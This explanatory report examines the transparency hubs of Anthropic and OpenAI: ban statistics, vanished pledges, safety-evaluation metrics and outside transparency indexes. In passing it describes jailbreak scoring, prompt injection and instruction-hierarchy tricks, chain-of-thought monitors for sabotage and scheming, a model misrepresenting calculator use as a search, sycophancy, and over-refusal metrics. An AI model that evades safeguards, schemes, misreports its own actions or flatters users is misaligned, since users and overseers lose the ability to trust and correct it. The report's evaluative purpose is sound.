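# AI companies' public transparency hubs: what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose, and what the law now requires

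## What a transparency hub is, and how Anthropic's works

A transparency hub is a web page that an AI company intends to keep up to date, where it gathers what it chooses to disclose about its models, policies and platform. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened one in February 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with a narrower page that May.

Much of a hub's content comes from types of documents that existed before hubs did. A system card is a long document that a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government, summit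 or coalition that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it.

A system card describes one model at one time, and readers don't expect its publisher to add next year's figures. Some information only makes sense as a series, such as how many accounts a company bans every six months or how often police ask it for users' data, so the company needs a page it can keep adding to. A permanent page also gives journalists and officials one place to start. But the company can change or delete text on that page without leaving an earlier version for comparison.

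Other developers have pages that overlap with Anthropic's hub. Google DeepMind collects its model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter, in one place, and xAI posts model cards and a risk management framework. Microsoft began publishing an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report in 2024. Meta runs a Transparency Center, though it developed around content moderation on Facebook and Instagram.

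### From a list of promises to a hub

Anthropic's hub began as a list of promises. In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the company had quietly put up a page of 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief presented the page as a way to "walk the walk" and as a possible start to an industry standard. An early copy, which Anthropic (2024) dated 19 November 2024, lists only eight pledges, but each combines many separate promises, which is presumably how the count reached 72.

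Anthropic launched the full hub on 27 February 2025 and gave two reasons for it. The practical one, which explains more of what the hub looks like, was that transparency schemes and voluntary commitments called for overlapping documentation, and the company wanted a single framework to meet them all, according to Plushcap's *introducing anthropic transparency hub*, a summary of the launch post. The other was public trust. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, which retells the same post, reports Anthropic's argument that developers of advanced AI owe the public an account of their safety protocols, especially while regulation is still taking shape.

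The hub has three main parts. The first contains model summaries, which Anthropic calls "Model Reports". A reader picks a model and gets a table of its capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes these summaries as highlights distilled from longer technical assessments. They save time, but a reader who wants to know how Anthropic ran a test still has to open the system card. Someone who reads only the summary sees what Anthropic chose to include from the system card, whose contents Anthropic also chose.

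The second part, "System Trust and Reporting", covers the platform rather than the models. It gives enforcement data: counts of banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government data requests. It also includes threat intelligence reports, a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and a link to Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act. The third part, "Voluntary Commitments", developed directly from the 2024 list.

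### One text for many pledges

Anthropic's commitments page, updated on 23 July 2026, is organised by theme rather than by pledge (Anthropic, 2026). Most passages have a line below them headed "Related Commitments". For example, the passage on risk assessment lists nine techniques, including red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures), testing by outside organisations, and certification under an international management standard. Anthropic links the whole passage to four pledges: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and the Trusted Tech Alliance.

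This spares the company from writing the same thing four times, but it also makes it hard to use the page to check whether Anthropic kept its promises. Each link connects a passage to a whole pledge, and none connects a specific promise to evidence that Anthropic kept it. The list of nine techniques opens with the words "we may employ", so it shows which techniques Anthropic has available but not which ones it used on which model.

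Anthropic relies on the hub most heavily in a filing outside it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts a questionnaire in which companies report how they follow the Hiroshima code. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the hub, and most of those contain nothing else. The other three are a bare "yes" to a question about incident reports, a short account of staff training, and a paragraph on how users learn that they are talking to an AI.

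The hub text that Anthropic points to does not always answer the question. One item on the questionnaire is whether the company has an insider threat detection program, a way of catching employees who might steal or sabotage. Anthropic referred the reader to a hub section titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and to the section on risk assessment. In the early copy of the commitments page, neither section describes such a program, and the words "insider threat" appear in the heading but not in the text below it. By July 2026 Anthropic had shortened the heading to "Cybersecurity Safeguards".

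The filing is fixed at 15 April 2025, but Anthropic has since changed the hub. It has renamed several of the sections that the answers cite and changed the commitments in some of them. In April 2025 the company told the OECD that it published a card or addendum "with each model release". On the current hub, it promises one with each new model *family* release, which is a weaker commitment if models are later added to a family. Anyone who follows the 2025 answers to the hub today is reading 2026 text, and the OECD's page has no warning about this.

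### The enforcement data

The counts of banned accounts are the best test of what a reader can learn from the hub, because they are recurring figures that Anthropic publishes nowhere else in such a regular form. Anthropic (2025) published the first set at the hub's launch, on a page then called "Platform Security", and has since added figures six months at a time. The last two columns come from dividing the published figures.

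| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Neither column gives the rate of wrongful bans. Using overturns per ban would mean assuming that everyone who never appealed was rightly banned, although some of them will have given up, opened a new account, or never learned that they could appeal. Overturns per appeal covers only the people who appealed, and there is no reason to think they resemble the rest. A programmer who has lost access to a tool needed for work will probably appeal, while a spammer with a thousand automated accounts probably won't appeal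 every ban.

The published figures allow for a wide range of wrongful bans, even assuming that Anthropic's reviewers never make a mistake and that wrongly banned users appeal at least as often as banned users in general. If every wrongly banned user appealed, the 42,000 bans overturned in the first half of 2026 were the only wrongful ones, or 0.4% of all bans. If wrongly banned users appealed only as often as everyone else, about 3.5% of the time, there were some 1.2 million wrongful bans, or 10.6%. The true number could be anywhere between the two. The range is wider still if reviewers can make mistakes, since Anthropic reviews its own decisions and the hub has no outside check on them.

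A low success rate for appeals does not show that Anthropic bans carelessly, since accurate banning would also produce one. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet published during a wave of complaints about bans, nonetheless cited the failure of nine in ten appeals as proof that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one. The rise in the success rate, to about three times its level in the previous half-year, may be a better reason for users to worry.

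Anthropic does not explain on the hub why it rose or why bans went up nearly eightfold. One possible cause is enforcement of the age limit. According to the July 2026 commitments page, Anthropic now disables accounts that show signs of belonging to someone under 18 and restores them if the user proves otherwise through an outside verification service. Anthropic does not define its terms closely enough to show whether an adult who passes that check counts as a ban, an appeal and an overturn, or as none of these. User growth must also account for part of the rise in bans, but the hub does not give the total number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate a ban rate.

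The grounds for a ban have changed too. In the first edition Anthropic named only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. Anthropic (2025) kept that wording in August 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) widened it to violations of the company's policies, "including" four: the Usage Policy, the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the Supported Region Policy, which governs the countries where people may use Claude. The total now combines bans for using Claude from an unsupported country with bans for trying to write ransomware, and there is no breakdown. Perhaps Anthropic had been counting such regional bans all along and only corrected the description. Readers cannot tell, so they do not know how much of the doubling between the first and second halves of 2025 reflects more misuse. The later jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million bans was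 not caused by another change in wording, because Anthropic (2026) used the same four-policy wording in July 2026 as in January.

The Usage Policy changes over time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that from 12 November 2026 the policy forbids networks of fake websites built to sway search engines and AI answers, and no longer bans political campaigns outright from using Claude to target voters personally. The next half-year's count will therefore cover time under both the old and new rules.

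Anthropic has told investors how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, which the hub does not report. In its filing to sell shares to the public, it estimates the figure at 5% to 7% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A count of accounts can't show this, because a large business customer and a throwaway free account each add one to the total.

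The child-safety figures are similarly hard to compare, though Anthropic has added detail over time. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, went from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 613, then 5,005, then 15,079. At first Anthropic used only hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it had added classifiers, which can flag images not yet in any database. Better detection would raise the count even if users' behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic also changed the unit from "pieces of content" to "reports".

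For the first half of 2026, Anthropic split the total into 12,614 hash matches, 2,018 images found by classifier, and 193 reports of other kinds, such as grooming. Those add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap on the page. The gap may be a harmless result of how reports were categorized. Readers can find it only because Anthropic published a breakdown along with the total, which it doesn't do for its ban figures.

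Anthropic reports most carefully on government requests for user data. In its fourth report, covering July to December 2025, it counted two demands for the content of conversations, which concerned eight accounts, and it handed over data both times. It also received 20 demands for other data, such as names and email addresses, and supplied data in seven cases. The report separates requests by type and gives the number of accounts and the outcome, so readers can work out how often the company complied. The exception is national-security requests, which Anthropic reports a year late and as a range (0 to 99 for 2024).

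### The pledges that disappeared

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies agreed with the Biden administration on voluntary commitments, including security tests before release and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. In early March 2025, days after the hub's launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that these commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's site. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that the deleted material included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse remained on the site.

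Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied on X that the edit did not change anything of substance, that it had caused confusion, and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. The outlet paraphrased him as saying the removal was not intentional, which goes slightly beyond the words it quotes.

Anthropic later restored the 2023 pledge. It is fourth of eight on the commitments page dated 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), as it was in the early copy stamped 19 November 2024. Neither copy has a note about the removal. Anthropic archives the page by half-year, so an edit that it makes and reverses between two archived copies doesn't appear in either.

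The copy dated November 2024 must have been edited later. It mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which the company launched in February 2025. It also links to the "Platform Security" page, which dates from the same month. We therefore can't tell from the date whether the copy comes from before the removal or after the repair.

Lasting edits are easier to catch by comparing the copies line by line. In the early copy, Anthropic states that it does not by default train its models on what users type or receive, including free users. The corresponding passage in July 2026 states that customers can opt out of training, which implies that Anthropic now trains on some customers' data by default. The early copy also describes the Usage Policy as prohibiting activities related to political campaigns or elections, but by August 2025 the prohibition covered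 only "disruptive and deceptive" ones. The later pages do not note either change or give a date or reason for it.

Comparing copies of the hub page cannot reveal that Anthropic dropped a commitment if the page never mentioned it. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the hub has only one sentence about the change, stating that the new version reflects the company's current understanding of AI and catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any safeguard already in force and that it introduced regular Risk Reports to compensate. Earlier copies of the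 hub page do not mention the pause commitment, so its removal left no visible change there.

Anthropic included a dated change log in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two configurations of a single model (Anthropic, 2026). One entry corrects the executive summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The hub's pages have only a "last updated" line. For now, the closest thing to a change log for company promises is Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It is run by The Midas Project, the outside group that published *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

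## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and the Deployment Safety page

OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025, eleven weeks after Anthropic opened its hub. OpenAI's hub contained only test scores for its models, with no enforcement data or list of pledges.

OpenAI was under pressure at the time. In *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, Wiggers (2025) noted that critics had accused the company of rushing safety tests on some flagship models and releasing others without a technical report. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model had become sycophantic, applauding users' ideas, even dangerous ones.

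*Safety evaluations hub* (이, 2025), a set of slides for a lab seminar at Seoul National University, presents the hub as OpenAI's response to the sycophancy episode. According to the slides, OpenAI had missed the problem partly because it had no proper evaluation for sycophancy, and the new hub didn't have one either. OpenAI reported sycophancy scores three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

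Unlike a system card, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) promised figures "on an ongoing basis" and periodic updates. The updates matter because OpenAI often changes a model after release without renaming it, as it had just done with GPT-4o.

OpenAI also said that the hub covered only a subset of its safety tests, only for text, and offered a "snapshot" to read alongside the system cards. None of the hub's tests measured whether a model could help build a weapon. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share, so there is no guarantee that it will disclose every problem.

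### The four families of tests

**Disallowed content.** OpenAI gives a model requests that its policies forbid, such as requests for hateful text or advice on committing crimes, and an automatic grader scores the answers. The metric *not_unsafe* is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies. A second metric, *not_overrefuse*, is the share of harmless requests the model complies with. Readers need both because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which already used both metrics, gives an example of a harmless request a model might wrongly refuse: "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

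According to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025), most models on the hub in May 2025 scored 0.99 for declining harmful requests. They scored much lower for answering harmless ones, with o3-mini the highest at 0.80 and the rest between 0.65 and 0.79. Tests of this kind tend to use harmless requests that look suspicious, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that ChatGPT refused a fifth of ordinary questions.

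A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks that human testers had written and against StrongReject, an academic benchmark that applies known attack techniques to forbidden requests. For StrongReject it reported *goodness@0.1*, the model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt.

Suppose a tester disguises one forbidden request with 20 techniques, scoring each safe answer 1 and each unsafe answer 0. Goodness@0.1 is the average score on the 10% of techniques that work best on that request, which here means two. If the model answers safely 18 times and unsafely twice, its overall average is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is 0. If only one technique works, the average is 0.95 and goodness@0.1 is 0.5. The model gets a goodness@0.1 of 1 only if all 20 answers are safe. This is a sensible way to score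 a defence, since a real attacker will keep the techniques that work and drop the rest.

The hub is also easy to misread. In May 2025, its models scored between 0.23 and 0.85 on StrongReject and between 0.90 and 1.00 on the human-written jailbreaks. Much of that gap may come from the scoring, because OpenAI defined goodness@0.1 only for StrongReject, but eWEEK concluded that the models were robust to manual attacks and still vulnerable to automated ones. In August, OpenAI reported StrongReject results as a plain share of safe answers, and GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.981 depending on the type of request. A reader comparing the two pages could mistake this change in scoring for a sharp drop in successful jailbreaks.

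The hallucination tests measure how often a model states something false. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI ran both without web search, which makes them harder than normal use of ChatGPT. On SimpleQA, the models answered 9% to 59% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 41% to 86%. On PersonQA, they answered 17% to 70% correctly and hallucinated on 13% to 52%.

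Accuracy and hallucination rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can decline to answer. In the GPT-5 card, o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and hallucinated on 75%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got slightly fewer right (22%) but hallucinated on only 26%, apparently because it left about half the questions unanswered.

**Instruction hierarchy.** OpenAI's models can receive instructions from a system message, from the developer of an app built on the model, and from the user. They should obey the system message first and the user last. The tests check whether they do so when instructions conflict. In one, the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. In May 2025, scores for conflicts between developer and user ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, so users could get the weakest model to ignore the developer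 most of the time.

Outsiders can repeat only some of these tests. SimpleQA and StrongReject are public, but according to one source, OpenAI had not published PersonQA or the details of its disallowed content sets.

### Saturation

OpenAI calls a test saturated when it no longer shows meaningful differences between models. Its standard test for disallowed content was nearly saturated when the hub opened. If two models score 0.992 and 0.995 on a test with 1,000 prompts, they differ by three answers, and a second run could reverse their order. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the standard test was no longer useful for measuring small changes and said it would soon stop publishing it.

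The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of long conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores spread out again. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored 0.790 on harassment, 0.831 on violence and 1.000 on extremism.

If OpenAI collects prompts because the old model failed on them, that model will score badly on those prompts, and a new model will tend to look better even if it fails just as often on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect for its set of jailbreaks, which OpenAI designed to defeat earlier models, and describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as expected. The size of an improvement over the previous model is therefore hard to interpret, though a drop in score would be worrying.

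Recent models have saturated some of the harder tests too, so by September 2026 OpenAI had retired two of its tests for prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email).

### What became of the hub

OpenAI revised the hub at least once. An undated tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes a version with Production Benchmarks and a newer variant of SimpleQA. Neither was in the hub at launch, and OpenAI did not introduce Production Benchmarks until July 2025. That October, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) still linked to the hub and listed it among the company's transparency measures.

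A copy of the hub from February 2026 bears the date 14 May 2025 and lists only the original tests. The copy comes from a mirror outside OpenAI's own site and was probably out of date, so it does not show that OpenAI never updated the page.

In August 2026, the further reading list on OpenAI's main safety page began with a link to a "deployment safety hub", followed by individual system cards, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages. The list did not include the Safety Evaluations Hub. OpenAI may have kept the Safety Evaluations Hub online, and may even have kept updating it, but it is unclear which models it added after launch or when it last changed the scores.

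### From one table to a library

OpenAI's newer site, *Deployment safety*, collects system cards and addenda. It existed by March 2026, when the GPT-5.4 card linked to the site's entry for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose release led to a dispute over California's SB 53. In November 2026 the front page listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber, addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, and cards for image and voice models. OpenAI has also moved older documents there, including the card for o3 and o4-mini, which predates the hub.

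The library covers far more than the hub did, including images, agents and dangerous capabilities. Some addenda also do what OpenAI had promised the hub would do. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model after retraining it to respond better to people in distress. But the library only holds the cards OpenAI chooses to write. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without safety evaluations of its own.

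One measure is much harder to follow from model to model in the library. The table below shows what happened to the hub's four families of tests in two later cards.

| Topic | Hub, May 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Standard and challenge sets | Standard set, Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks, simulated users, estimates from user traffic |
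| Jailbreaks | StrongReject (goodness@0.1), human-written prompts | StrongReject (share of safe answers) | Multi-turn attacks |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, PersonQA | SimpleQA, two other public benchmarks, ChatGPT prompts | No section |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting messages, tutor, secret phrases | Secret prompts, protected phrase | No section |

Each card compares the new model with one or more predecessors, but OpenAI warns against linking these comparisons across cards. It takes the comparison scores from the latest versions of the older models, as it did again in an August 2026 addendum for GPT-5.6, so the same model name can refer to different versions in different cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI adds that policies, graders and datasets also change, and that readers should generally not compare that card's results directly with scores from earlier cards.

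A fixed table would have avoided this problem, but only by keeping tests on which every model scores 0.99. OpenAI could have replaced those tests and still avoided the problem by running each new test on all its available older models and publishing the results in one place. The hub looked like it would become roughly that.

OpenAI also edits cards after publication. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log, with entries such as a correction to health scores after a misconfigured test. A change to the GPT-5.4 card is harder to trace. One section covers whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that this ability had "improved substantially" on tests of "agentic misalignment", which include sabotage and scheming, and was near 100%. The web version of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System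 Card* (2026) now lists the same group of tests among those with "substantial regressions". OpenAI suspects that a flaw in the test explains much of the drop. A note in the section gives the date of the update, 24 April, but not the reversal of the finding, which a reader would have to discover by comparing the page with the March PDF.

### Estimates from real conversations

The GPT-5.4 card also estimates how often the model will violate policy in ordinary use, which the hub never did. Scores on difficult prompts can't provide this estimate. About 21% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers to those prompts broke the harassment policy, but on a sample of conversations representative of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply, or about 47 violations per 100,000. Both figures describe the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects fewer violations to reach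 users.

To make the estimate, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying information and deletes the last answer. The new model writes a replacement, and an automatic grader checks it for violations. After release, OpenAI can run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the estimate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For harassment, an error of that size would put the true figure at about 31 or 70 per 100,000, so the four decimal places in the card overstate the estimate's precision.

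The two kinds of test can give opposite results on whether a model has improved. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking on the difficult prompts for harassment, hate and sexual content, but better on all three in the estimates from user traffic. OpenAI did not report any of the three declines on the difficult prompts as statistically significant.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared estimates from user traffic with results on difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a violation had changed by at least half between one model and the next. The traffic estimates correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases. Results on the difficult prompts did so in 7, about what chance would produce. The main tables in OpenAI's cards rely on the difficult prompts, so they are a poor guide to whether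 ChatGPT is getting safer. The difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under stress and for studying harms too rare to show up in a sample.

The new method is weaker when little has changed between models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it beat assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The method can't reliably detect differences as small as the apparent improvement on harassment, from about 56 violations per 100,000 to 47. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The study's predictions used a version of the method that OpenAI had updated after GPT-5.4's release, so the results don't directly test the figures in the card.

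The sample also excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to check its estimates directly. Outsiders can make rougher estimates using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is accurate enough for an outside researcher to notice if a published rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

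## What outside assessors found missing

Two groups regularly grade AI companies on what they disclose. Both assess everything a company has made public rather than grading its hub separately, so a company with thorough system cards and a poor hub could still score well. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the hubs. One group also publishes its reasons for every point, and readers can use them to work out how much the hubs contributed.

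### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, that other products run on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of these models on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing something, such as the computing power used to train the company's main model. The scores mostly don't measure whether the disclosed practices are good. On several indicators, a company that says it has no policy earns the same point as a company that publishes one.

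The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic got 46 for Claude 4 and OpenAI got 35 for o3. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic missed, for its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), describes the drop as a decline in transparency. But only 9 of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, so the drop doesn't mean that companies published 30% less. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with any rough description of what its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did.

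The list of companies changed too. The researchers scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

Some of the decline in scores is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to submit reports on themselves. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the project, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to do so in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. That probably lowered scores, since much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies first made public in those reports. Anthropic's five-point fall and OpenAI's fourteen-point fall are therefore hard to interpret, and the comparison between the two companies within 2025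 is more reliable.

The table shows the share of points earned in the weakest areas, with two others for comparison.

| Area | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages, subjects, access | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| Training compute, energy and emissions | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Impact: who uses the model and for what | 29% | 29% | 14% |
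| How the company acquired its training data | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Usage policy and its enforcement | 69% | 100% | 60% |

Both companies score better on disclosing risks than on disclosing what went into their models. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to withhold details of their training data, and Wan and colleagues suggest that developers see their computing power as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned every point in both areas, so developers who withhold this information are at least partly choosing to.

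Outsiders can rarely check the test results that companies publish. Only IBM, of the 13 companies, released enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can do well on a question if it saw the answer in training.

### How many points came from the hubs

Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents and sent it to the company for comment. A search agent built on Claude 4 helped them. For each of the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, it found relevant information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators. A hub is supposed to make such information easier to find by putting disclosures in one place.

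The evidence file, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, cites hub pages for 15 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned the point on 11 of them. The file cites only the hub for three of those points, and also cites a system card or some other document for the other eight.

One of the three is for enforcement statistics. The file quotes the hub's counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans for the first half of 2025, and any such numbers satisfy the indicator. The researchers give a quarterly report that counts violations by type as an example of a good answer, but they didn't require one, and Anthropic doesn't provide one. OpenAI left the question blank and received no credit.

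Another indicator is for listing the company's commitments to governments. Again, the researchers checked that a list existed, not whether the company had kept those commitments.

The third is for disclosing how people can detect text written by Claude. The hub describes no detection method, but Anthropic writes there that watermarking is mostly for images and that it continues to explore the technology. The researchers accepted this as an admission that the company doesn't watermark Claude's text, which is enough under the index's rules.

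The failures are more informative about what a hub could add:

- **Outside testing.** Anthropic names the organisations that tested Claude before release. It doesn't give the terms, such as who paid whom and whether the tester could publish bad results without Anthropic's permission. OpenAI lost the same point for the same reason.
- **Misuse.** Anthropic publishes threat intelligence reports and counts of child-safety reports. The researchers wanted a policy on when the company makes a misuse incident public, and found none. Without one, readers can't tell whether a quiet six months means few incidents or few publications.
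- **Basic facts about the model.** Anthropic discloses what kinds of input Claude accepts but not its size or architecture. It argued that it should get the point anyway, or that the researchers should split the indicator so that companies get credit for the parts they disclose.

Anthropic also objected to some of the questions. When asked how many customers had early access, it replied that it wasn't clear how this "reflects how responsible we are being". That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, which are more useful to investors, copyright holders or competitors than to people worried about safety. But it doesn't apply to the terms of outside testing, which affect how much weight readers should give the test results.

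Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores a report that OpenAI prepared and submitted itself. Companies prepared these reports in May and June 2025, just as the Safety Evaluations Hub opened, but OpenAI never mentions the hub in its answers. It relied on the o3 system card for its risk tests, which earned it the point. The hub would have added little, because the index covers one model at a single time, while the hub was meant to show how scores changed between models and updates.

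For the same reason, a company gets no credit for recording changes to its hub. All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, Anthropic with its developer release notes and OpenAI with its model release notes, but neither document records edits to the company's safety pages.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

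The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, with a C+ overall, and OpenAI second, with a C. Both companies got their highest grades for information sharing, a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), while OpenAI's fell from a C+. The earlier edition criticized even the best companies for lacking independent oversight and concrete safeguards.

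The B+ for information sharing and the 46 out of 100 for transparency differ mostly because the two indexes count different things, and partly because the Stanford researchers finished their scores in 2025. None of the ten indicators in the institute's information-sharing domain covers training data, compute or the number of users, where Anthropic lost many points in the Stanford index.

Five of the ten concern participation: reporting to the G7 process, signing the EU Code of Practice, making the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The other five cover system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), documents describing how the model should behave, incident reporting, how openly leaders talk about extreme risks, and lobbying on safety laws.

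This is a broad idea of information sharing. A company can publish a great deal and still refuse to endorse a ban on superintelligence. It can also file a report that contains very little, as Anthropic did when it answered most of the G7 questionnaire with references to its hub. The institute says its G7 indicator tracks whether companies submitted "detailed" disclosures, but it sets no fixed weights within a domain, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's filing helped its grade.

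The Stanford method is easier to check. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and anyone can read and dispute their reasons for each point. The institute's experts use more judgement, so they can mark down a policy that exists but is weak, which a yes-or-no indicator usually can't do.

Neither group can verify companies' individual claims. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Anthropic miscounted its banned accounts or OpenAI misreported a test score, both indices would probably repeat the mistake.

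### Do companies keep their promises?

Listing pledges can earn a company a point in one index, and signing them can help its grade in the other. Fewer researchers have checked whether companies keep them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had each followed through on the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden administration.

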